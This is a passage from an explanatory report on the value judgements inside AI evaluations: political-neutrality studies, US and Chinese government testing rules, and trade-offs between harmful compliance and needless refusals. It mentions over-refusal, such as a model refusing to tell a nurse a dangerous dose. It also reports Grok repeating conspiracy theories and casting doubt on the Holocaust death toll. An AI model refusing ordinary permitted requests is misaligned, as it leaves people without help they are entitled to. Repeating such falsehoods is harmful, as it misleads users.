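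When there are only a few answers to choose from, minimizing the gap in approval can still give odd results. It would select an answer with approvals of 0.60 from side 1 and 0.63 from side 2 over one with 0.90 and 0.62, although the second answer would raise side 1's approval by 0.30 and lower side 2's by only 0.01. Maximizing the approval of the less satisfied side would select the second answer. If the possible answers varied continuously, both rules would lead to the same point, where the frontier crosses the line of equal approval.

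To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and the minimum wage, and collected ten prompts on each, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. The prompts ranged from neutral to strongly charged on either side. Each prompt received eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five models each gave their default answer, and GPT-5.4 wrote three more, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answers had a short opening, a paragraph for each side and a closing that described the trade-offs, all in at most 150 words.

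Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and read one AI response on each. They then rated each response on seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
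| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Each side approved more of answers that argued its own case, but by less than 10%. The balanced answer was the point of maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Compared with GPT-5.4's default answers, approval of the balanced answers was 0.08 higher among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals.

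Default answers leaned liberal for every model except Grok. Grok's averages were almost equal, but its answers were on the Pareto frontier for only one issue in 20, so they were often like answer D. Its answers also leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation, which its average doesn't show.

Participants chose one of five levels of agreement, and the researchers counted "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75. A score of 0.68 means that the average participant was somewhat positive about the balanced answers, not that 68% of people approved. Approval was lower for charged prompts, just as OpenAI's models did worse on charged questions in its own test.

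On some issues, balanced answers were much less popular with one side than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. On shifting police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant who disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin".

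Participants saw only one answer per issue, so the study doesn't show whether they would choose a balanced model over a partisan one. Even a small drop in approval might lead many people to switch.

Like the participants in HUMAINE and the OvertonScore study, these people came from Prolific. Their racial makeup was close to that of the US population, but most were women, their average age was 40, and about three quarters were under 50. The researchers aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, and raised the pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract enough conservatives. Age and other demographic traits made little difference to ratings once the researchers accounted for people's positions on the issues, so the age imbalance may not matter much. A bigger limitation is that each answer received only about 19 ratings, so the study can compare kinds of answer but can't reliably identify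 the most neutral answer to a particular prompt.

### Do the judges agree?

Three of the studies tested models from some of the same companies, but not the same versions. The *NewsBench* column gives the share of answers that passed its neutrality test in May 2026, then the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning answers (or the reverse) among failed answers that clearly leaned one way.

| Company | Readers' perception, 2025 | Liberal minus conservative approval in PARETO | *NewsBench* |
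|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 0.12 | 75%; 15.5 to 1 left |
| Google | Close to neutral | 0.07 | 83%; 4.9 to 1 left |
| xAI, which makes Grok | Second most left-leaning | 0.01 | 70%; 4.2 to 1 right |

All three studies found that OpenAI's models leaned further left than Google's, which is good evidence because their methods differed so much. They disagree about Grok, which looks left-leaning in one study, balanced in another and right-leaning in the third. xAI may have changed the model between studies, but the studies' different definitions probably matter too. The *NewsBench* ratio counts only failures, while PARETO averages approval over all answers, so a model that failed in both directions could have a small average gap in PARETO.

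Even the agreement about OpenAI may not hold outside the United States. Chalmers University of Technology reports that, of the six models in the Swedish study, GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral and balanced texts. Swedish readers might still have disliked them.

### Third positions and smaller groups

In PARETO, Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue instead of by party. This fits people's opinions better, since most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers to the study's four questions. But two sides can still be too few. Both PARETO and the OvertonScore study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights". The OvertonScore study found six viewpoints, while PARETO's participants had to choose one of two, so someone who wanted both had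 no group whose approval counted separately.

The definition of maximum equal approval can include more groups, but someone has to decide how many. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With four sides, a group would need 25%. Guaranteeing a place to the 5% with a mixed view on gun control would require 20 sides, far too many for a 150-word answer. The method includes views that enough people hold, regardless of how good the arguments are. The researchers would make exceptions, such as for incitement to violence, so they would still have to judge some views themselves.

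Equal approval also gives small and large groups the same weight. If 80% of people are on one side and 20% on the other, each member of the smaller side counts four times as much as a member of the larger one. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, instead counts an article as neutral if it presents significant views "fairly and proportionally" and doesn't exaggerate fringe ones. By that standard, giving equal space to a side with few supporters could be biased. Stray and colleagues say their formula could use proportional approval, but they prefer equality because it treats the two sides alike.

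Treating the sides alike may still favour the more powerful one. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities are often the weaker side, so equal weight helps them, and that people often disagree about which side is stronger. The first reply fails when the smaller group has more power, as landlords often do in disputes with tenants. Harrison reports that Hall raised a related concern about the slant study, that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

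### False answers that please both sides

PARETO covers only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Approval is a poor test of factual accuracy. If most people on both sides of the debate over police funding wrongly believe that crime in their city has risen, an answer that repeats the mistake might get more approval from both sides than one that corrects it. The accurate answer would then be off the Pareto frontier, and the formula would reject it.

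Stray and colleagues generally expect the opposite, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. This is plausible when one side knows about an error and has a reason to complain, but it doesn't protect against errors that both sides share. The researchers leave the question to future work. Restricting the test to value questions doesn't remove the problem, since arguments about the minimum wage, for example, depend partly on how many jobs an increase would eliminate. None of the seven statements that participants rated was about accuracy.

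*NewsBench* scores accuracy separately from neutrality, which is useful because a model can do better on one than the other. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the neutrality test on 82% of prompts, but only 59% of its answers had no claims that the AI judge marked as false. The judge was sometimes too strict, so the true share of accurate answers is probably higher.

An evaluator could combine the two approaches by having experts check the facts first and then asking opposing sides which accurate answers they approve of. The order matters. Suppose the experts found a false claim in answer B from the earlier example after both sides had voted, and removed B. D would then be on the frontier, because neither A nor C has more approval from both sides, and it would win with approvals of 0.50 and 0.50. It would be better to correct B and ask both sides again.

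## What happens when governments choose the political values to test for?

A company can ignore a researcher's definition of neutrality more easily than one from a government that buys its products or decides whether it may offer them. Since 2025 the US government has been adding political neutrality requirements to its AI contracts, and China has a standard for testing AI services that the public uses. US officials also test Chinese models for signs of the Chinese state's views.

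### The executive order and the case for it

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles.

The first principle is truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

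Trump argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but has a duty as a buyer not to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. One of his examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The argument applies whichever party someone supports, because taxpayers of every political view pay for a federal chatbot, and a veteran who asks it about benefits didn't choose its politics and may have no alternative.

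The order is less neutral than this argument, because the only dogma it names is one that conservatives oppose. Trump's description of DEI includes "concepts like" systemic racism and unconscious bias, which are political slogans but also subjects of academic research. If an analyst at a health agency asks why deaths in childbirth differ by race, an accurate summary would cover studies of discrimination, and an official could object to it as ideology.

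The rule for developers is also mainly about intention and secrecy. A model that leans left because of its training text, without anyone planning it, doesn't break that rule, though it might still not be a neutral tool. Trump also told the budget office to let vendors meet the requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Studies that measure how slanted answers look to readers therefore can't show on their own that a developer has broken the rule.

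### What vendors have to disclose

Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the order into instructions for agencies in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dated 11 December 2025. He repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more if it thinks its planned use calls for it.

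| Subject | What an agency may also request |
|---|---|
| Instructions and training | System prompts, content filters, steps that affect accuracy, and any development work outside the US |
| Foreign rules | Changes made to comply with another government's regulations |
| Tests | Results and methods of bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts, and benchmark scores |
| Controls | Tools for adding instructions, comparing models or showing sources |
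| Resellers | Filters, prompts or training that a reseller has added to someone else's model |

Anthropic's own test is also based on pairs of political prompts. But Vought's memorandum doesn't specify any questions, metric or pass mark, so a vendor whose model treated both sides equally on 95% of pairs couldn't tell whether that was enough, and two agencies could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

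Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, including a process for their staff to report violations. New contracts must contain the principles, and an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies should change existing contracts "to the extent practicable" before they use an option to extend them.

The requirements don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. They also don't cover AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. Agencies don't have to apply them to models they get under a free open-source licence, but should still check those models against the principles. The order has no expiry date, but the memorandum expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget director extends it.

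### How the Energy Department applied the rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter that gives the department's contracting officers a clause to put into contracts. It is dated 8 May, eight weeks after Vought's deadline, and covers purchases in which AI is a predominant part. For now it excludes the contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories, because the department found the policy complicated to apply to research.

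The clause defines neutrality more broadly than Trump did. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whether or not anyone intended it to. Under this wording, a study showing that readers found a model slanted would be relevant evidence.

The broader definition can conflict with truth-seeking when the evidence favours one side, as it does on the causes of global warming. The clause contains no rule for deciding which principle should take priority.

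It is also unclear who writes the tests. Contractors must look for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias using "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which describes the tests as both provided by the contractor and defined by the government. Contractors must recheck compliance every year, or as often as the government specifies, and give officials a summary on request.

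If the department finds a serious violation, it can notify the contractor in writing and set a deadline for fixing the problem at the contractor's expense. A contractor that misses the deadline can lose payment for the affected work, get a bad record that counts against it in future bids, and eventually lose the contract.

### The government's own benchmarks

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government, so its contract terms affect many agencies at once. Its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have let the government test a contractor's system at any time with benchmarks it could keep secret. GSA published a revised draft in June, which the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins compared with the first in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding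 Requirements* (2026). The final wording followed at the end of September, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
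| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | No manipulation in favour of any dogma | No general ban |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, but it must disclose them if it penalizes a contractor for bias | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
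| Contractor's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by GSA | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final clause has been mandatory for new GSA contracts to buy AI since 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to purchasing policy that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, so it is not yet a permanent regulation. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause to its main standing contracts with suppliers in November.

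GSA cut the list of principles, but contractors must still provide documents on request about how they test for "unbiased AI principles". The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is also new to most AI testers and is easy to apply only in extreme cases. If someone asks for a summary of the rules on school lunches and the model adds a plea to make lunches free, the plea is unsolicited and ideological. But if someone asks about the history of voting and the model explains that Southern states used poll taxes to keep Black people from voting, officials might disagree about whether the explanation is necessary context or ideology.

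### Too much government control, or too little?

In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other civil-liberties and technology groups asked GSA to remove the principles from the June draft. They objected that GSA hadn't explained how developers should implement or measure "historical accuracy" or "objectivity". With undefined standards and its own benchmarks, the government would have wide discretion to decide who had complied. A developer afraid of losing a contract might then adjust its model to suit the administration's politics.

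GSA addressed part of this in its final version. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the four groups, expects the reduced clause to do much less harm, but thinks an official could still interpret "objectivity" broadly enough to put pressure on a vendor. The risk exists whichever party is in power, since a later administration could use the same clause to treat doubts about climate policy as unsolicited ideology.

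Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, worries that Vought's memorandum subjects vendors to too little scrutiny. It lets them evaluate themselves and decide how much detail to give, although they benefit from good results. An earlier budget-office memorandum required independent evaluation of AI purchases, but this one doesn't mention it. Hickok adds that a person who gets a biased answer usually has to complain to the vendor. Agency staff can also use the reporting process Vought required, but this doesn't help members of the public who use an agency's chatbot.

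Hickok's main example is Grok. xAI signed an 18-month federal contract in September 2025, before the memorandum, for $0.42 per agency. A coalition that includes Hickok's organization warned the budget office that Grok had repeated conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use.

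It is harder to say whether Grok is also partisan, because the three American studies of slant disagreed. An official could cite a study to support either keeping or dropping Grok. The Holocaust answers, however, break the rule on truthfulness whatever "neutral" means.

EPIC's coalition wants the government to have less power over the results, and Hickok wants the government to rely less on vendors. An independent evaluator with a published definition of bias would largely address both objections, as long as officials couldn't choose the evaluator for its politics.

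### China's standard

China's rules also cover AI that the state doesn't buy. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, is mainly for AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. It supports the system for providers to register these services with the authorities. Universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies that the standard covers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

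The standard describes a "test question bank" as a collection of questions that can make a model produce risky output. Developers can use the bank to improve a model and test it again. A bank needs at least 2,000 questions, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, which also notes that the standard is formally a recommendation. The 2024 version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had separate banks for harmful content and for refusals.

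China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes separatism or damages the country's image. At least 90% of a sample of a model's output must also contain none of 31 listed risks. Many of these risks, such as discrimination and violations of privacy, would be familiar in other countries, but others are political.

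A single threshold, like Anthropic's average, can hide failures. If the questions were spread evenly across the 31 risks, a model could get every question on three of them wrong and still score 90.3%. But the threshold does define what counts as passing, which the American documents don't.

A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content and answer all others, so it can't comply by refusing everything. It must answer an ordinary question about the Communist Party's history, for example, while avoiding the political risks. Providers must also work to make output fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The American principle of truth-seeking has no equivalent of the "mainstream perception" requirement, under which a true but unpopular statement can count against a model.

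China's system also includes self-assessment, which is Hickok's main complaint about the American one. Under the 2024 version, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, providers assess their own services and submit the report when they register. Unlike in the American system, they assess them against the state's list of risks. CSET's introduction to the current standard questions how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

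### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. In 2025 it asked politically sensitive questions of DeepSeek's models, three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models.

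In a later evaluation, CAISI (2025) used more questions and reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. The results aren't comparable with those of the earlier evaluation, so they can't show whether Chinese models became more or less aligned with the party in between.

CAISI presents a higher score as a sign of more censorship, but the score measures agreement with talking points, which is different from censorship. A model that refused to discuss any sensitive subject would agree with no talking points and so appear completely uncensored. An evaluator would need to report refusals separately to catch this.

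The score also covers only one government's narratives. A matching test could check how often models repeat Washington's disputed claims about its own wars. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes NIST, described the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. His framing is a reason to look closely at the method, but the result is plausible because Chinese developers must follow rules that favour the Communist Party's views.

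A model may be unable to do well on both countries' tests. If a user asks whether Taiwan is part of China, an answer supporting Taiwanese independence would probably count as separatism in a Chinese test, while one giving only Beijing's position would probably raise the model's CCP alignment score. A developer could sell a different version in each country, and Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask what a vendor has changed to satisfy a foreign government.

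### Who can challenge a result?

The tests differ in who writes the questions, how much outsiders can see and what happens to a company that does badly.

| Rules or test | Who writes the questions | What is public | What a company can do after a bad result | What failing can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Mostly vendors | The principles and whatever vendors publish | Correct the problem | The contract |
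| Energy Department clause | Contractor or government; the wording is unclear | The clause | Correct the problem within a set period | Payment, reputation and the contract |
| GSA clause | Government | The clause | Improve the model or dispute a termination | Suspension, the contract and up to 25% of the order in shutdown costs |
| China's standard | Providers, working from the state's list of risks | The 90% threshold and the list | Change the model and test it again | Registration, and so legal access to the Chinese public |
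| CAISI's tests | US government | Results and a description of the method | Criticize the method publicly | No set penalty, but buyers may avoid the model |

A company that fails to satisfy the US government can still sell the same model to everyone else, whereas China's rules affect what the whole public can use. The American rules could have wider effects, though, if developers find it cheaper to adjust one model for all their customers than to maintain a separate version for the federal government.

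Most of the remedies in the table let a company correct its model but not challenge the test. An American contractor can appeal against a termination, but it would need to see the questions and the grading to argue that a benchmark was slanted, and GSA's March draft gave it no right to see either. Members of the public have even less recourse, since Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

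Governments, like other test-makers, have good reason to keep some questions secret from developers. They could still publish the definition of bias, the pass mark, a sample of questions and the grader's error rate. They could also give a contractor the full record of any answers they use against it.

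## Which value judgements does a metric contain?

Anyone who sets a pass mark for an AI system decides how many errors to tolerate. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s that such decisions require value judgements, even when scientists make them in ordinary research. Their argument also applies to the metrics in AI evaluations.

### How much evidence is enough?

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the best-known version of the argument. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive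 risk".

Suppose a company wants to claim that its model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Testers send the model 299 randomly chosen harmful requests, and it refuses them all. If the true rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the testers would need 688 requests. Statistics can determine how many requests are needed for a given risk of error, but not which risk to accept. A one-in-twenty chance of error might be fine if the worst replies are rude poems, and much too high if they are instructions for making a poison. But a stricter standard can delay a safe model that people would find useful.

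Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by pointing out that scientists also take such risks earlier, when they turn observations into data. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, several groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as showing tumours makes a study more likely to overstate the danger, and leaving them out makes it more likely to understate it.

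Graders of AI replies must decide whether to count borderline cases as harmful, such as a reply that explains the general chemistry of explosives without giving a recipe. If 20 replies in 1,000 clearly help with something harmful and another 40 are borderline, the model's compliance rate is 2% if graders exclude the borderline replies and 6% if they include them.

### Harmful help and needless refusals

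A safety test usually has to account for two kinds of error. A model can help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, for instance by declining to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous. Here are two hypothetical models.

| Model | Harmful requests it complies with | Harmless requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 20% |
| Y | 5% | 4% |

Which model is better depends on how bad each error is. Let w be the number of needless refusals that are as bad as one harmful compliance. In a test with 100 requests of each kind, X's errors add up to 2w + 20 and Y's to 5w + 4. Y is better if

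5w + 4 < 2w + 20, which means w < 16/3, or about 5.3

An evaluator who thinks one harmful compliance is as bad as ten needless refusals should therefore choose X, and one who thinks it is as bad as three should choose Y. Averaging the two error rates gives 11% for X and 4.5% for Y. That average sets w to 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad whether or not anyone on the team believes they are.

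The 5.3 figure also assumes that harmful requests are as common as harmless ones, which is unlikely outside a test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend combining a benchmark's failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant situations occur in real use. This adjustment changes the threshold greatly.

| Share of real requests that are harmful | Y is better if one harmful compliance is as bad as fewer than |
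|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 needless refusals |
| 10% | 48 |
| 1% | 528 |
| 0.1% | 5,328 |

If 1% of requests are harmful, then 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 harmless ones. Choosing X over Y prevents three harmful replies and causes 1,584 more needless refusals. That might be worthwhile if the harmful replies would help someone make a nerve agent, but probably not if they would only contain swear words.

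Most safety benchmarks don't distinguish failures by severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

Ignoring severity means treating every failure as equally bad. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models, X and Y. X fails on 20, of which 10 are serious and 10 minor. Y fails on 50, of which 2 are serious and 48 minor. If a serious failure is more than 4.75 times as bad as a minor one, Y is the safer model, even without counting needless refusals.

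Needless refusals tend to hurt users, while harmful compliance, such as help with a scam or a poisoning, often hurts people who never used the model. Users' votes alone would therefore probably give harmful compliance too little weight.

### Fairness metrics that conflict

Metrics for whether a system treats two groups fairly can also conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova explained one such conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which concerns software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The software's maker replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims can be true, and usually are when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending.

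A filter that flags posts for breaking a website's rules has the same problem. Three measures describe its performance. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, detection is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent posts that it flags. If p is the share of a group's posts that break the rules, Chouldechova's identity is

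false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection

Suppose that half of group A's posts break the rules and a fifth of group B's do, and that the filter has 80% precision and 80% detection for both groups. The false-positive rates are then

Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%

Counting posts makes the reason easier to see.

| Out of 1,000 posts | Group A | Group B |
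|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Innocent posts | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |

In both groups, four in five flags are correct. But group A has more flags, and so more mistaken ones, and it has fewer innocent posts. An innocent post from group A is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as one from group B.

The website could reduce group A's false-positive rate to 5%, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If detection stayed at 80%, precision for group A would have to rise to 94%, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a post from group A than against one from group B. If precision stayed at 80%, detection for group A would have to fall to 20%, and most of its rule-breaking posts would stay up. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups break the rules equally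 often or the filter produces no false positives.

Each way of comparing the groups rests on a different moral claim.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Reason to want it equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 80% | A flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone |
| Detection | 80% | 80% | The website should enforce its rules equally, and protect both groups' readers equally |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | Innocent people should run the same risk of punishment |
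| Overall accuracy | 80% | 92% | All mistakes are equally bad, and both groups should suffer them equally often |
| Share of all posts flagged | 50% | 20% | Neither group should lose more of its posts than the other |

Which claim matters most depends partly on what happens to flagged posts. If the website deletes them automatically, the false-positive rate is especially important because it measures how often innocent people lose their posts. If a human moderator checks every flag first, a mistaken flag does less damage, and poor detection may be the bigger concern.

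The choice would matter less with a more accurate filter. With 95% precision and 95% detection, the false-positive rate would be 5% for Group A and 1.25% for the other group. Group A's rate would still be four times as high, but the difference would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

All these figures also assume that someone has correctly labelled which posts break the rules. Suppose that 100 of group A's 500 supposed violations are friendly uses of a word that outsiders take for a slur, and that the filter flags 80 of them. Group A then has 600 innocent posts, of which the filter flags 180, so the actual false-positive rate is 30%. The actual precision is 64%, although the website would report 80%. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes a similar problem with software that learns from arrest records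 to predict where crime will happen. Those records are a better guide to where the police have been than to where crimes have occurred.

### Choosing what to measure

Before weighing errors, evaluators must choose which abilities to test. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) compare this choice to the design of IQ tests. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do and praises them for it. Choosing which abilities belong in an intelligence test therefore involves judging which ones deserve praise.

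Some psychologists have tried to avoid value judgements by defining intelligence statistically. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and a method from the early twentieth century estimates a general factor, called g, that accounts for this correlation. But as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out, researchers still have to choose the tasks, and people have long worried that g varies with that choice. Psychologists also defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, and they chose those outcomes because people care about them.

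A test can help create the differences it measures. If a school gives more resources to children with high scores, those children will probably do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted their success. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that benchmarks can have a similar effect on AI research. Methods that do well on popular benchmarks attract money, researchers and specialized software, which help them do better on the next benchmark.

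*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) examines how values affect the direction of the whole field. Its main example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and neural networks soon dominated the field. They need a lot of data and computing power, and the contest rewarded accuracy without subtracting points for either. A contest that scored accuracy per dollar, or after seeing only a hundred photographs, might have favoured other methods. Rewarding accuracy alone also favours organizations that can afford the most computers and collect the most data.

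One contest can't explain all of the success of neural networks, which have since proved useful for translation, programming and much else. It's harder to know what the alternatives could have achieved with the same investment. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also give an example of a weakness that a benchmark can miss. When computers recognize objects, they rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, but the usual image tests don't penalize this.

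Companies also choose which results to publicize. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks mentioned in announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, 63.2% of which appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most common, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

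Tests of supposedly general knowledge also leaned heavily towards science and mathematics. Chemistry and physics make up 90% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. Ordinary users may care more about other subjects, such as health, the most common topic in HUMAINE.

Baack and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks in the announcements tested for safety problems or social bias. Companies often report such results in separate technical documents, which the study left out. Anthropic, for example, publishes its political even-handedness scores in its system cards. But someone who reads only the announcements would think that progress in AI consists mainly of better mathematics, reasoning and programming.

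Developers also increasingly write the tests for their own models. Companies fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported results. This can be reasonable, since a developer may know best what its new product is supposed to do, but it lets the developer decide what counts as success.

Companies may keep using a benchmark after it has been criticized. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report.

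### How toxicity became a score

Toxicity scoring shows how a metric made for one purpose can become a standard for another. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective, a free tool to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective scores each comment from 0 to 1, an estimate of the share of readers who would find it toxic.

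Researchers then began using Perspective to evaluate language models. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Samuel Gehman and colleagues gave models about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web, generated 25 continuations of each and scored them with Perspective. Many researchers adopted the method, partly because free automatic scoring is much cheaper than paying human raters. HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford University, also used Perspective.

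The score contains at least three value judgements. The first is the definition, which suits a website meant to keep people talking but omits much of what makes text harmful. A calm, polite argument that some ethnic group shouldn't be allowed to vote might score lower than a friendly message full of swear words. The score also estimates how many readers would object, not how badly the text would hurt anyone. Yu and colleagues make this point about safety metrics in general, and note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

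Another judgement is whose reactions count. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The raters often didn't know the dialect or who was speaking, and they labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect.

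The third judgement is how to summarize the scores. One of Gehman and colleagues' main measures is how often at least one of the 25 continuations of a sentence beginning is toxic. If each continuation independently has a 1% chance of being toxic, about 22% of sentence beginnings will have at least one toxic continuation (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22). A developer could accurately report either 1% or 22% for the same model. The higher figure makes sense if a single toxic continuation would do serious harm, as in an app for children, while the lower one is a better guide to what a typical user will see.

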